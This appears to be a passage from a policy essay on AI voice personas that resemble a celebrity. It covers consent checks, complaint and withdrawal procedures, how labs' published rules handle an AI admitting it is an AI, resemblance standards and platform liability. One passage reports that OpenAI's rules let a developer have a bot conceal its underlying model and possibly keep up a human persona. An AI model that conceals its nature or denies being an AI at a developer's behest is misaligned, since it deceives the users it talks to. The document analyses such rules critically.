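One reviewer should see the persona's name, portrait, demonstration script and publicity together, because two hints that are harmless separately can mislead when combined. The review has to include posts from executives' own accounts. OpenAI's *Ad tools terms* forbid advertisers from using an unauthorized digital replica, voice, likeness or endorsement. An AI company could reasonably apply the same rule to its own launch and also forbid references that only make sense if the audience is thinking of a particular star.

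The company should also put a short, checked statement about the model's voice in the system prompt. A language model's training usually includes nothing about who recorded its voice, so it may guess when a user asks, "Did Joan Kessler agree to this?" With the statement, Tally could answer, "No. I'm an AI, and Joan Kessler didn't record or approve this voice." If the actress wants to stay anonymous, Tally can decline to name her and still say that she isn't Kessler.

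A persona licensed from a real person needs different answers. If Kessler had licensed her voice to the company, the persona should answer no to "Are you Joan Kessler?" and yes to "Did she agree to this?" Testers should ask both questions in many wordings, since small changes in wording made a large difference in *RealityTest*.

### Complaints and withdrawal

The complaint form should be open to users and performers as well as to the person resembled. What the company does next should depend on the complaint:

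- If someone says the voice is a clone, the company can check whose recordings it used.
- If someone says it is a sound-alike, the company can pull out the casting file and rerun the line-up with that person's voice.
- If the complaint is about a post or an advertisement, the company can take it down the same day, which costs the actress nothing.

The person complaining will want to know how the company made the voice, but the actress who recorded it may want to stay anonymous. An independent reviewer could read the casting file, listen to the original recordings and report only the conclusion. Reporters from The Washington Post did something similar for Sky, but only after the dispute was public.

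The company should give one named executive the power to withdraw a persona. That executive shouldn't be the person who negotiated with the star or who is responsible for the product's growth. The executive could also take milder steps, such as renaming the persona, adding a notice or keeping the voice out of advertising while the investigation continues. A pause makes sense if the voice could really be a clone or a survey finds that many users think the star is involved, but not just because the star's lawyer has written.

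### What the laboratories have published

The largest AI companies have written rules on some of this. Their rules differ most on whether a customer can tell a model to pass as human.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its model Claude should behave, says that whatever the customer prefers, Claude should "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even when it is playing another AI persona (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). The word "sincerely" leaves room for fiction, so Claude has to judge whether the user really wants to know.

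OpenAI has been more willing to let developers decide. Its *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of its public rules for model behavior, made honesty a default that developers could explicitly override. In one example, a developer tells a bot called Fred to conceal that it is based on GPT-4, and in the approved answer Fred says it isn't sure. Fred admits to being a bot, but the section on lying had no separate rule for a user who asks whether Fred is human. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization around five values, including honesty and transparency. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that most rules are still defaults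 that users and developers can change. A developer may therefore still be able to make OpenAI's model keep up a human persona.

OpenAI deals with such developers mainly by contract. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban impersonation and deceit. They also ban using someone's likeness or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and implying that an AI holds professional credentials. These rules would cover a clone of Kessler's voice and Nora Field's nursing license. It is less clear whether they cover the natural voice of another woman who sounds like Kessler.

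Anthropic's contract rules also bar customers from using Claude's output to convince people that they are communicating with a human, according to the text reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. An older version of the policy required businesses to tell outside users of a chatbot that it was an AI. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* describes disclosure and human oversight as requirements for high-risk consumer-facing uses, such as legal and financial advice. The ban on posing as a human would cover Nora but not Tally, whose maker openly calls it an AI.

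Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, banned impersonating a living or dead person without explicit disclosure "in order to deceive". That rule depends on intent, so a user who made a sound-alike by accident wouldn't have broken it. Meta's spokesman has said the company bans direct impersonation but allows labeled parody. Meta's own celebrity chatbots showed that this policy is hard to apply.

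Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 but hadn't yet used it in training. According to THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Those priorities don't help a casting team decide whether a voice is too similar to a real person's.

OpenAI's 2024 statement that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice" is still the clearest public statement about resemblance. It doesn't cover accidental likeness, or what a company should do when users notice one. None of the rules described here covers how a model should answer when a user asks whether the person it resembles agreed to this.

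Kessler would also find these rules hard to enforce. A usage policy is a contract between a company and its customers, and she isn't a party to it. The Model Spec and the constitution are voluntary, although the FTC can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice. Models also don't always follow these documents. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that its models' compliance with its Model Spec ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Those figures cover the whole document, so a company still has to test the answers that matter for its persona.

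### How much resemblance is too much?

People who accept every step above can still disagree about the standard a company should meet. There are three main positions.

One view is that a company may use any voice as long as users don't wrongly believe that a real person took part or approves. The best argument for this view is that nobody owns a way of speaking. Kessler is harmed when people think she works for Tally, but it is hard to say what she loses when they only notice that Tally sounds a bit like her. This view is also the best for lesser-known performers, because they can sell their natural voices no matter whom they sound like.

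This standard's drawback is that it lets a company hire an imitator, add an effective notice and profit from a star's fame without paying her. California law may not allow that. The standard also gives little protection to an ordinary voice actor whose voice a company clones. Hardly any users know who she is, so few will be deceived, and she has to rely on consent and contract rules instead.

One possible standard is to avoid any resemblance that many users would recognize. Its supporters can point out that labels often fail and that a company has plenty of other voices to choose from. A company can also use a line-up to test a persona against this standard before launch, without working out what users believe about licensing.

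Rejecting voices that resemble a famous person's would harm other actors. Suppose there are 100 famous actresses, and users think 1% of other actresses sound like each of them. If these likenesses are independent, only about 37% of the other actresses resemble none of the hundred (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Out of 400 applicants, about 250 would lose the job because they sound like someone famous. The real number could be much lower, but it would grow as more actresses became famous.

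**A lab should seek a license whenever someone notices a resemblance.** If Tally reminds people of Kessler, the company probably gains from it, and paying her is a simple way to share that gain. Companies already buy such licenses. If Kessler agrees to one, it prevents a dispute, and users who think she approved are right.

But Kessler could refuse, and the actress who recorded Tally would then need a stranger's permission to work. If Kessler agrees, the company might take Kessler's fee out of the actress's pay. Users who think they are hearing Kessler's voice would still be wrong. The standard also gives companies a reason not to check for resemblance, since they only have to pay for what they notice. It is also unclear whom they should pay when a voice resembles three people.

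The best standard depends on whether the voice is synthetic or a real person's. A company should drop a synthetic voice if many users would recognize it as a particular person's, since no actress loses work as a result. An actress's natural voice deserves more protection, so the company should be free to use it unless it chose her because she sounds like someone else, misleads users or exploits the resemblance. If the company wants to use the resemblance, for example by mentioning Kessler in an advertisement, a license makes sense. This standard is stricter than OpenAI's 2024 statement for synthetic voices and about as strict for human ones, though it adds a duty to check.

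### Personas built by users and business customers

A company whose tools let anyone create a persona can't run a survey for each one. OpenAI lets users build and share customized versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. Its service terms make the builder "solely responsible" for a GPT's content "as between you and OpenAI". This applies only between the builder and OpenAI, so a star who never agreed to the terms can still sue OpenAI. The terms also refer users to a reporting feature and let OpenAI remove any GPT without notice.

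Whether she would win in the United States is uncertain. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from many claims over what their users post, but it has an exception for intellectual property claims. The Ninth Circuit applies that exception only to federal intellectual property, which helps platforms defeat claims under state publicity law. In 2021 the Third Circuit disagreed and let Karen Hepp, a television newscaster, proceed with a claim against Facebook over an advertisement that used her photograph. Section 230's protection is also doubtful when a company's own model writes the persona's replies, as Character.AI's did for Emilie.

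Sora, OpenAI's video generator, has both a weak and a strong way of checking consent. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that after users made deepfakes of the actor Bryan Cranston, he, OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies issued a joint statement in October 2025 about protecting voices and likenesses. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that users who upload a picture of someone must attest that the person consented. This check is weak because anyone willing to deceive people will attest falsely. Sora's "characters" feature is stronger because it lets people choose who may use their likeness and voice, and revoke that access.

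A platform can check personas more closely as their audiences grow. When a user creates a persona, the platform can use software to look for a real person's name, portrait or voice, and ask for proof of consent. The software will miss hints such as "Morning, early birds", so a human should review any persona that becomes popular. A review after 10,000 interactions would have caught Emilie. In the EU, the Digital Services Act already requires hosting platforms to let people report content they believe is illegal, which will often include unauthorized clones.

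Business customers can do more of this work themselves. If the company behind Tally built it on another firm's model, that company should run the casting, testing and marketing review, because it chose the voice, the name and the launch post. The model provider's contract can require the company to keep the records and produce them after a complaint. OpenAI's Prompt-to-Voice terms already require customers to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. They also exclude the feature from OpenAI's promise to cover customers against certain legal claims, so a customer sued by Kessler would have to pay for its own defense. Customers therefore have a good reason to check for resemblance, but a small start-up that loses may have no money to pay Kessler.

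The model's developer should itself train the model to admit to being an AI whatever the customer's instructions, because no customer can be relied on to do this if a human persona sells better. The developer won't know whether Kessler licensed her voice to a customer, so it should require the customer to say whether she did, and train the model to answer "I don't know" when the customer hasn't said. The developer can also suspend a customer that ignores complaints, but it should first let any performer who recorded the voice explain where it came from.
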